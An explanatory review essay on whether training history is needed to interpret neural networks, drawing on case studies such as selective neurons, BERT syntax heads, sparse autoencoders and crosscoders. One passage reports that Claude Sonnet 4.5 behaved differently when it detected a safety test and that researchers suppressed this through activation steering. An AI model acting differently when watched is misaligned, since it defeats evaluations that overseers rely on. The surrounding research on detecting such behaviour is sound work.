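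This is the best evidence here that algorithms in language models can be stable, but it covers only a few simple tasks. The main models came from the Pythia family, whose developers used the same data in the same order for every size, which may have made the models more alike. The result does not conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's, because a model can keep a general function, and most of its methods, even when individual heads change what they do.

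The tools for reading networks also add some variation. Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activity into recognisable features, can find different features when they start from different random weights. Two analyses of the same model may therefore disagree.

Learned algorithms seem most stable when researchers describe them as a sequence of functions, such as representing numbers as waves or copying a name, and least stable when researchers describe them by particular heads, units or frequencies. How stable the functions are depends on the task and the stage of training. The general method changed within a run in grokking and in fading in-context learning, and the BERT models learned different rules from the same data.

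## Two views of what the final weights can tell

Researchers had to compare several training runs, or several moments in one run, to find out how much learned algorithms vary. Someone who only wants to understand a single finished network might not need these comparisons. Most work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to figure out the computations inside trained networks, uses only the finished weights. Critics think that researchers who ignore training are likely to misread what they find.

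### The case for the final weights

Once training ends, a network's output depends only on its architecture, its weights and its input. (When a language model picks words at random, the random numbers matter too.) Two training histories that end in the same weights, as can happen in the two-weight problem, therefore produce networks that behave alike on every input. A complete account of how the weights turn inputs into outputs would cover all of the network's behaviour, even if it never mentioned training.

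Neel Nanda, the first author of the work on modular addition, took this view in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). He compared interpretability to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form, the instructions a computer runs. When he was asked how much of the field was about the final network and how much was about what training had encouraged, he replied that "to a first order, it's entirely about looking at the final network". His own project began with the finished network and only then went back through training.

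In *200 COP in MI analysing training dynamics*, part of his list of concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability, Nanda advises researchers to understand the final model before studying its training, for practical reasons. Networks already have a confusing number of dimensions, and studying them during training adds time as another. Insights into training might also help people build better models faster before they understand how those models work. He still sees good reasons to study training, such as finding out whether deception would develop suddenly or gradually.

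Some definitions of mechanistic interpretability leave out training. Under the narrow definition in *Mechanistic?* (2024), the field looks for the causal mechanisms that lead from a network's input to its output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a phrase from the philosophy of science, "explaining why by explaining how". Here, "why" means why a network gives a certain output, not why training produced such a network.

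Researchers can also check an explanation without any training history. An essay in Transformer Circuits Thread describes an image classifier with separate detectors for a dog's snout, fur and eyes in one layer. A simple classifier trained on that layer's activity could recognise dog heads accurately, which might suggest that the layer already detects them, although the network combines the features only in a later layer. Tracing the weights, or switching off parts and seeing what changes, can correct this mistake. Gao's *An ambitious vision for interpretability* sets out the goal of fully understanding neural networks through simple, rigorously faithful circuits. One test of a circuit is whether it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is meant to explain, and that test needs only the finished model.

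Researchers often have only the finished model. Naomi Saphra, a critic of the final-weights view, acknowledges in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, even when they give some access to a model's internals. Access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

The argument from the weights is valid for a complete account of a network, but nobody has such an account for a large network. Existing explanations cover a few behaviours and leave out most of the weights, so researchers have to judge which structures matter.

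### Just-so stories about networks

Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) argues that these judgements go wrong when they ignore how the network developed during training. For centuries, Europeans believed that other birds raised cuckoo chicks out of hospitality. Once people understood how such behaviour evolves, they saw that the cuckoo was exploiting its hosts. Saphra compares many explanations of finished networks to just-so stories, which invent a purpose for a trait without looking at how it developed.

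A structure that looks useful may be left over from early training, like the human tailbone. In 2023, Nanda said he knew of no concrete example of such "vestigial organs" in networks but would be very surprised if there were none. Another structure may have mattered only because a later one needed it to develop, or it may be a side effect that never had a use. Abilities can also compete, as when an animal with a strong sense of smell relies less on its eyes.

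Saphra points out that switching off a structure to test whether the network still uses it can also be misleading. Suppose a unit outputs 5 for every input. Setting it to zero could ruin the network's answers because later layers have always received that 5, even though the unit carries no information about the input. Now suppose two units each add 3 to the score of an answer that needs only 2 to be chosen. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the answer, but removing both does.

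Better tests can handle both cases without checkpoints. Researchers can replace the first unit's output with its average value, and they can remove units in groups. But a thousand units form 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or more, so nobody can test them all. A record of which units changed when an ability appeared would help researchers choose which groups to test.

Saphra makes a similar point in the Quanta interview. If a structure is responsible for an ability, one might expect the two to arise together. Their timing is useful evidence but not decisive. In the modular addition network, the rotation circuit grew for thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs improved. Two changes can also coincide without one causing the other, as Trott points out in *How a model got its weights*. Trott and a colleague found attention heads that changed just as a language model began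 to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They then switched off those heads at every checkpoint. This had no effect before the model could distinguish the meanings, but made it worse at doing so later.

Saphra accepts that researchers can establish some things from a finished model alone, such as that a unit responds to some property or that a layer retains certain information. She also agrees that causal claims need experiments as well as observations of training. She proposes that researchers who analyse a final model repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints. This takes little extra work for models like Pythia, whose developers published their checkpoints, but outsiders cannot do it for most commercial models.

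### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, turn this argument into a research programme that asks, "why did the model develop this behavior?" They criticise the habit of training a model and correcting its faults afterwards, or "fix it in post", as film-makers say. One of their examples is DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". Its developer, OpenAI, secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the images more varied but left the model's bias in place.

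They propose three abilities as signs of progress, each harder than the one before:

- **Predicting training** means forecasting a property of the model before the run ends, and ideally before it starts. Developers can already forecast the final loss from a model's size and the amount of computation.
- **Intervening on training** means noticing that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirecting it, for example by changing the data before a model memorises private text.
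- **Designing training** means choosing a property in advance and building a procedure that reliably produces it. Suppose developers want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in official US employment statistics. Using the same proportions in the training data is not enough, and no known training method achieves the goal.

Biderman and colleagues do not treat these abilities as proof of understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier runs, or find a good procedure by trying enough settings, without knowing why either works. Their best example of prediction, forecasting loss, also relies on fitted curves, so it shows that training can be predictable but does not explain what a model learns.

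Progress on other properties has been slower. In 2023, Biderman and others tried to use smaller models and early checkpoints to predict which passages a large language model would memorise, and concluded that their method was not good enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective. Researchers first study the finished mechanism, then look for traces of it in earlier checkpoints, so for now the study of training often depends on studying the final weights.

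Many engineers see no need for a deeper theory, because large experiments, benchmarks and later corrections keep producing better models. Biderman and colleagues accept that these methods work, but reply that without predictive theories, developers can't anticipate failures or infer much about the next scale from success at the current one. This is a good reason to want such theories, though studying training may not provide them.

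People who work on safety may also object that models are already in use, so reducing harm cannot wait. Partial knowledge of a finished model can be enough for this. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test. Researchers suppressed this awareness by changing the model's internal activity, which let them study how it behaved when less aware of being tested. They did not need a full explanation of the mechanism or of how it developed during training.

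Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term measures are often necessary and want to supplement them. They also claim that recurring failures, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards, result directly from fixing faults after training. Their evidence shows that these fixes are often fragile, but it does not show that better training would have prevented every such failure. The claim has more support for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the text used to train models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not learn the targeted knowledge, and later fine-tuning could not easily teach it.

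### Development in phases

Another programme, developmental interpretability, looks for a mathematical account of how structure forms in a network. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) compare this approach to the study of embryos, which explains an animal's body through the main steps of its growth. They expect much of a network's structure to form in phase transitions, which are sudden changes from one kind of solution to another. If so, researchers could understand a network one transition at a time instead of all at once.

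The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, in which the most probable solution can switch abruptly as the amount of data grows. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that most sudden changes during training are transitions of this kind. The theory describes Bayesian sampling, not a single training run, but they argue that the two are related because both depend on the shape of the loss.

They also list four ways the programme could fail. Transitions might be too rare to account for most structures, or so frequent that nobody can pick out the important ones. Each transition might involve most of the network, which would leave researchers with the original problem. Or the structures might be too isolated from one another for understanding them to explain the whole network.

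Later evidence is mixed. Estimates of the learning coefficient in transformers have changed at the same time as known events in training. In 2025, researchers applied the measure to individual attention heads in a two-layer model and found a previously unknown circuit for common sequences of tokens, including sequences with gaps. But nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. In some small models, many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and only their combined effect looked sudden. This gradual development makes the first kind of failure more plausible.

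Even supporters of the programme do not think researchers need to examine every training step. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the post, guesses in a comment on it that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition.

### Four questions about one network

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four different questions as one.

| Question | Can the final weights answer it in principle? | What limits the answer in practice? |
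|---|---|---|
| What does the network compute now? | Yes | Complete accounts exist only for very small networks |
| Why did it come to compute this? | No | Researchers need records of training, and often new runs with something changed |
| Would another run do the same? | Not from one network | Repeating a large run is expensive |
| How will further training change it? | Yes, together with full details of that training | Working out the result usually means running the training |

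Nanda's argument is about the first question, while Biderman and colleagues are mainly interested in the others. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out a similar division of labour, in which mechanistic interpretability has mostly described what networks learned, leaving room for work on how and why those mechanisms form. The two sides disagree only over whether researchers can, in practice, reliably answer the first question without studying training.

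If different histories can end in the same weights, the weights can at most rule out some histories. Similarly, switching off an induction head in a finished model can show that the model now needs the head for in-context learning, but not that the ability developed because the induction circuit formed. To test that, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form the whole circuit, which normally needs two layers. One-layer models then gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the ability appeared earlier.

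Researchers cannot answer the third question from one run's checkpoints either. They need other runs, but may need only the final weights of each. Comparing runs throughout training can show when they diverge and whether they later converge. Trott describes a 2025 study of language models trained on the same data in the same order but from different starting weights. Their predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged, and later slowly converged again, mainly in the larger models.

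The answer to the fourth question can depend on more than the weights. Suppose two runs of the two-weight problem are both at (1, 2), where the gradient is zero, so the models give identical outputs. The first run is at rest, while the second uses momentum with β = 0.9 and has just taken a step of (0.1, 0.2). If training continues, the first stays at (1, 2), but the second moves to (1.09, 2.18) and its output for the training example rises from 5 to 5.45. If developers discard the optimiser's stored state before fine-tuning, the two models will change in the same way when trained in the same way.

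Knowing a model's training history can still be a useful shortcut. The copies of GPT-2 that forgot least when fine-tuned with their original optimiser must differ somewhere in their weights, but knowing which optimiser the developers used is much easier than finding that difference. The same applies to dangerous knowledge. A model that never learned it and one that was later trained to withhold it might both refuse the same questions, but fine-tuning could make the second provide it much more easily.

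## Cases where training history changed the reading of a network

Researchers have tested whether studying training helps explain several structures that looked meaningful in finished networks. In some cases, the first interpretation changed after researchers examined saved checkpoints or made deliberate changes during training. In others, a better test of the finished network would have been enough to change it.

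### Neurons that respond to one class

Image classifiers often contain units that respond strongly to one class of image, such as dogs, and weakly to the rest. It is tempting to conclude that the network recognises dogs by means of such a unit. A common measure of a unit's class selectivity is

(m − r)/(m + r),

where m is its average activity for the class that activates it most and r is its average activity for the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for other images has a selectivity of 0.5. The measure is 0 if the unit is equally active for every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

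In 2018, Morcos and colleagues switched off units in trained classifiers and found that selective units were no more important than the others. But when another team switched off units in groups, selectivity seemed to help. Such tests can miss the effect of units that duplicate each other. They also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, since a trained network may depend on a unit it could have learned to do without.

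Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed training by subtracting α times the average selectivity from the loss, so a negative α discouraged selective units and a positive α encouraged them. With α = −1, the average selectivity of ResNet18, an 18-layer network, fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced set of ImageNet photographs, rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 20 while losing about 2 percentage points of accuracy. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

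A network could in principle keep the same selectivity despite the penalty by spreading it over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that they were less selective in the penalised networks than in ordinary ones.

These experiments did not explain why networks develop selective units at all. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues investigated this in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), using checkpoints of ResNet-50, a deeper network, trained on ImageNet for 90 passes through the data. Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first pass. It then fell within a few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers. Switching off selective units in the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first few passes than later, although switching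 off random units always did more damage than switching off selective ones.

The researchers then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers at different times, with α = −20.

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start to the end | Lower, with no recovery in 60 passes |
| First four passes only | Lower at first, but recovered by about pass 20 |
| From the end of the first pass, or later | Almost none |

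Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in these layers are vestigial, left over from a brief period when they helped the network learn. They suspect that the network first learns a crude shortcut, in which early layers pick out classes and later layers pass the result along. In support, they found that early and late layers represented images similarly at the start of training and less similarly afterwards.

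There is stronger evidence that selectivity appears early than that networks need it early. Networks recovered once the penalty stopped, so suppressing selectivity early mostly delayed learning. A milder penalty (α = −1) applied from the start made little difference in ResNet-50 and improved accuracy in ResNet-18. A penalty as strong as α = −20 may also disrupt an untrained network in ways besides reducing selectivity. For example, the penalised networks predicted a few classes too often during the first passes through the data.

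Reducing selectivity improved accuracy on only one of the datasets, and selective units in the last layers of ResNet-50 remained important throughout. Biderman and colleagues' summary of this work, that selective neurons damage performance and are a remnant of early training, is therefore a little too strong. For the early and middle layers, tests on the finished ResNet-50 had already shown that selective units mattered less than random ones. Researchers needed the checkpoints to find out where these units came from, and new training runs to find out whether a network could work without them.

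### Attention to grammar

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns by filling in hidden words in text. After training, some attention heads in these models specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might connect "nests" to its adjective, "ugly", and another to its verb, "builds".

Removing these heads from a finished model had done more damage than removing others, which suggested that the model used them for grammar. But as Saphra points out in *Interpretability Creationism*, grammatically linked words such as "football match" also tend to occur together, so a pattern that looks grammatical may partly reflect how often words appear together. Also, among models trained with different seeds, those with more of this attention pattern were not better language models.

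Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT models with 12 layers and three different seeds, and followed two scores through training. One was the share of words for which the attention heads picked out the right grammatical partner. The other was accuracy on BLiMP, a test in which the model should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. To date a sudden change in a score f, they looked for the time t at which this quantity was largest:

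[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

For example, if a score is 50, 51 and 60 at three evenly spaced checkpoints, the value at the middle checkpoint is (60 − 51) − (51 − 50) = 8.

The attention pattern appeared abruptly between training steps 20,000 and 30,000, while the loss was falling steeply. The grammar score jumped shortly afterwards. This order fits the idea that the pattern enables the model to handle grammar, but does not prove it.

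To test this, Chen and colleagues added a loss term equal to λ times the attention between grammatically linked words. A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives results after 100,000 steps. "Language tasks" is the average score on GLUE, a set of tasks for which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

| Attention pattern | Loss | Language tasks | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
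| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 75% |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training prevented the sudden jump in the grammar score, but the final score was still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had found other ways to handle some of the grammar. Promoting the pattern lowered the loss early in training but made the model worse later, without improving its grammar. Someone who saw only the finished model might have expected that strengthening such a sensible structure would help.

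The timing of the suppression also mattered. When the pattern was suppressed, the loss dropped suddenly at about 6,000 steps, which suggests that the model had learned an alternative strategy. If the researchers stopped the suppression well before that point, the attention pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. If they stopped it well afterwards, the pattern never made its usual jump. Stopping during the change produced the worst models on every measure. The data and the final training objective were the same in all these runs, so the results are good evidence of path dependence, at least over the 100,000 steps.

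The benefit of brief suppression is less certain. The researchers chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss of the durations they tried, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

Besides removing specialised heads, the penalty discouraged every head from using one linked word to predict the other, because it applied to the strongest attention between the two. The experiment therefore shows that BERT's grammar depends on attending to linked words, but gives less evidence about whether particular heads have to specialise in this. Switching off heads in the finished model is a better test of which ones it uses now, but could not have shown that the pattern helps grammar to develop, or that learning another strategy first can prevent it.

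### Sudden gains under a smooth curve

BERT's sudden drop in loss was large enough to see in the overall curve. Smaller drops can disappear when researchers average the loss over many kinds of example. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 yes/no tasks, some more common than others. The loss on each task fell sharply, but at different times, so the average fell smoothly. The average took about 23 times as long to fall as the typical drop on a single task.

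The loss on a task that needs two computations can drop in two steps. In another of their experiments, each answer was "no" only if two parts of the input, one specific to the task and one shared with other tasks, were both "yes". Suppose a network can compute only the specific part. When that part is "no", the answer is certainly "yes". When it is "yes", the answer depends on the shared part, so the network can only guess. If each case occurs half the time, the average loss is half a bit. The loss on one such task leveled off near this value, then dropped again when the network learned the shared part.

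In these experiments the researchers knew the tasks in advance, but nobody has a full list of the skills a model learns from ordinary text. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that looks for these skills automatically. It divides the change in each example's loss among different directions in which training moves the weights, then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. If movement in one direction lowers an example's loss by 0.3 and movement in another raises it by 0.3, the total loss stays the same, but POLCA shows both changes.

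Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on artificial arithmetic and on English text. In both, it found groups of examples on which the model suddenly improved, and these groups corresponded to recognisable skills. Researchers could have tested a finished model for the same skills only if they had already thought of them, and they could not have told from the scores when the model learned each one.

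Minniti and colleagues point out that a sudden gain on a task could come from a single reusable computation or from several that the network acquired together, so the gain alone does not identify what the network learned. A method that searches many groups and directions may also find some sudden gains by chance, so a gain is more convincing if it recurs on new examples or in another run.

### Features that appear without training

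Some misleading interpretations come from the tools that researchers use to read networks. One of them is the sparse autoencoder, the separate network that splits a model's activity into features. It is useful because a layer produces a list of numbers for each token, and each number may help to represent several unrelated things. If a is this list, the layer's activity, the autoencoder computes

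f = σ(W_enc·a + b_enc)

â = W_dec·f + b_dec,

where σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. Training makes the reconstruction â as close as possible to a while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is a possible feature, such as "text about football" or "the word *the*", and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that this feature adds to the activity.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used 64 features for every number in the layer and let 32 be active at once. A layer with 768 numbers therefore has 49,152 features. That is far too many to label by hand, so researchers ask a language model to read passages where a feature is active and write an explanation. They then test whether a language model can use the explanation to judge which tokens activate the feature. A score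 of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Heap and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The explanations for the random copies often scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. Scores fell to near chance only when the network received a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

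Part of the reason may be that a random layer can preserve structure in its input. Suppose the input is D·z, where z is a sparse list of properties of the text and each column of D is the direction for one property. Multiplying the input by random weights W gives (W·D)·z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder could find the same properties in the output even though the layer has learned nothing. Real layers include non-linear steps, but in small experiments random networks with such steps still had sparse outputs, sometimes sparser than their inputs.

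Features in trained and random networks differed in how many tokens activated them. Heap and colleagues measured this using entropy. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random copies, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. Training had therefore added something that the standard scores did not detect.

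The problem may not affect every kind of model. In earlier work, explanation scores did separate trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Autoencoders also found much more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find something useful in trained language models. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing useful there.

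Testing for this problem needs no training history, because researchers can randomize the weights in a copy of any model whose weights they have. Nor is training history needed to test for the dependence on random seeds that Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 and that Biderman and colleagues point out. If two autoencoders applied to the same finished network produce different features, the network's training cannot explain the difference. Some apparent features also depend on the text researchers choose to inspect. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that neurons in BERT could seem to encode simple concepts partly because the datasets were narrow.

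These faults complicate comparisons between checkpoints. If researchers train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint and a feature appears in only one, the network may have changed, or the autoencoders may have divided the network's activity into features differently. Training several autoencoders on the same checkpoint would show how much they vary without any change in the network.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

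Another solution is to use one set of features for all the checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, did this with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reads several sources of activity together. If a_t is the activity at checkpoint t, the crosscoder computes

f = σ(Σ_t W_enc,t·a_t + b_enc)

â_t = W_dec,t·f + b_dec,t.

The list f is the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own decoder, W_dec,t. The length of a feature's column in this decoder measures how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. If the lengths at four successive checkpoints are 0, 0, 0.6 and 1, the feature formed after the second checkpoint. The penalty that keeps f sparse also pushes the length towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is not needed.

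Ge and colleagues studied one middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random starting network, dropped and recovered at about step 128, and then faded. Others began to form at about step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Most features also changed direction around step 1,000, so much that their new directions were nearly at right angles to their old ones.

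In the smaller model, most features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. That share is high given how many checkpoints came from the start of training. A feature that formed at step 1,000 could appear in at most about two thirds of them, and one that formed after step 10,000 could appear in at most 12 of the 32 (38%), even if it never faded. The share of checkpoints is therefore a poor measure of how many training steps a feature lasts.

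More complex features tended to form later, though the trend was modest. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, while those that recognise repeated sequences, as induction heads do, mostly appeared between 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features from the smaller model. The correlation between these ratings and the time when each feature was strongest was 0.31, so timing accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the ratings.

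Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affected behaviour, using sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers" rather than the nearer "desk". They estimated each feature's effect by multiplying the change in its activity between singular and plural versions of a sentence by how steeply the model's preference for the right verb changed with that activity. Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark where a phrase such as "near the desk" ends. Removing a few tens of the most important features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a similar number restored it.

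An ordinary autoencoder and the same removal test could have identified the features that the finished model uses for this task. The checkpoints also showed the order in which those features formed, and that different features had the largest effect at different points in training.

Getting this extra information takes a lot of computation. The crosscoder for the smaller model had 98,304 features and needed a separate encoder and decoder for each of the 32 checkpoints. Studying a single layer, with 768 numbers in it, therefore took about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as in the model itself. The researchers also had to run all 32 checkpoints on the same text.

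One drawback of sharing a list of features is that each feature has to respond to the same text at every checkpoint, and only its strength and direction can change. If a network gradually widened a feature from the word "football" to sport in general, the crosscoder might show one feature fading and another growing. Using a crosscoder also removes the mismatch between separate autoencoders, but another crosscoder might still find different features because each starts from random weights.

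### Measuring one attention head at a time

The learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the allowed loss falls, offers a way to follow training without first choosing a set of features. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured it for single attention heads. They fixed all the other weights, let the head's weights wander randomly near their current values, and calculated

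λ ≈ nβ·(average loss nearby − loss at the current weights),

where n is the number of examples and β controls how far the weights can wander. If nβ is 1,000 and wandering raises the loss by 0.02 on average, the estimate is 20. A higher value means that the head's weights have to be set more precisely, which suggests that they store more information. Researchers can also measure the loss on a particular kind of text, to see how much a head matters for it.

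The model was a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. The heads' coefficients followed similar paths at first but later diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by the shapes of their curves, the groups matched types they had identified separately by looking at what each head attended to and what happened when they switched it off. In the second layer, induction heads and heads that match brackets had low coefficients. Heads that had memorised many common sequences had high ones.

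The two induction heads also differed in how they handled computer code. At the end of training, they had nearly the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. When the researchers switched off that head, the network's predictions worsened most in passages with punctuation and special characters. This finding did not depend on training history, because the researchers could have measured the coefficients on code and switched off the head using only the finished network.

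Training history contributed more to the discovery of the multigram circuit mentioned earlier. Multigrams are common sequences, with or without gaps, such as "neither … nor". A single attention head can learn simple ones, but complex ones may require heads in different layers to work together. The two-layer model behaved like a one-layer model for the first part of training, so Wang and colleagues expected this cooperation to begin when the two models' behavior started to differ. They also suspected that it would displace some of what the heads had learned about simpler sequences.

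To look for this, they compared each head's coefficient on ordinary text with its coefficient on text that contains only the simpler patterns, generated by a one-layer transformer. These comparisons across training pointed to a circuit involving heads in both layers, and the researchers supported the finding with other interpretability methods. The training record gave them clues about when the circuit formed and which change in the heads to look for, though someone could in principle have found the same circuit by switching off combinations of heads in the finished model.

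The theory behind these estimates assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Nobody knows the true coefficient for a transformer, so Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values. Each combination of head, checkpoint and kind of text also needs its own estimate, with its own random search around the weights. Measuring all 16 heads of this small model at 100 checkpoints on two kinds of text would take 3,200 estimates.
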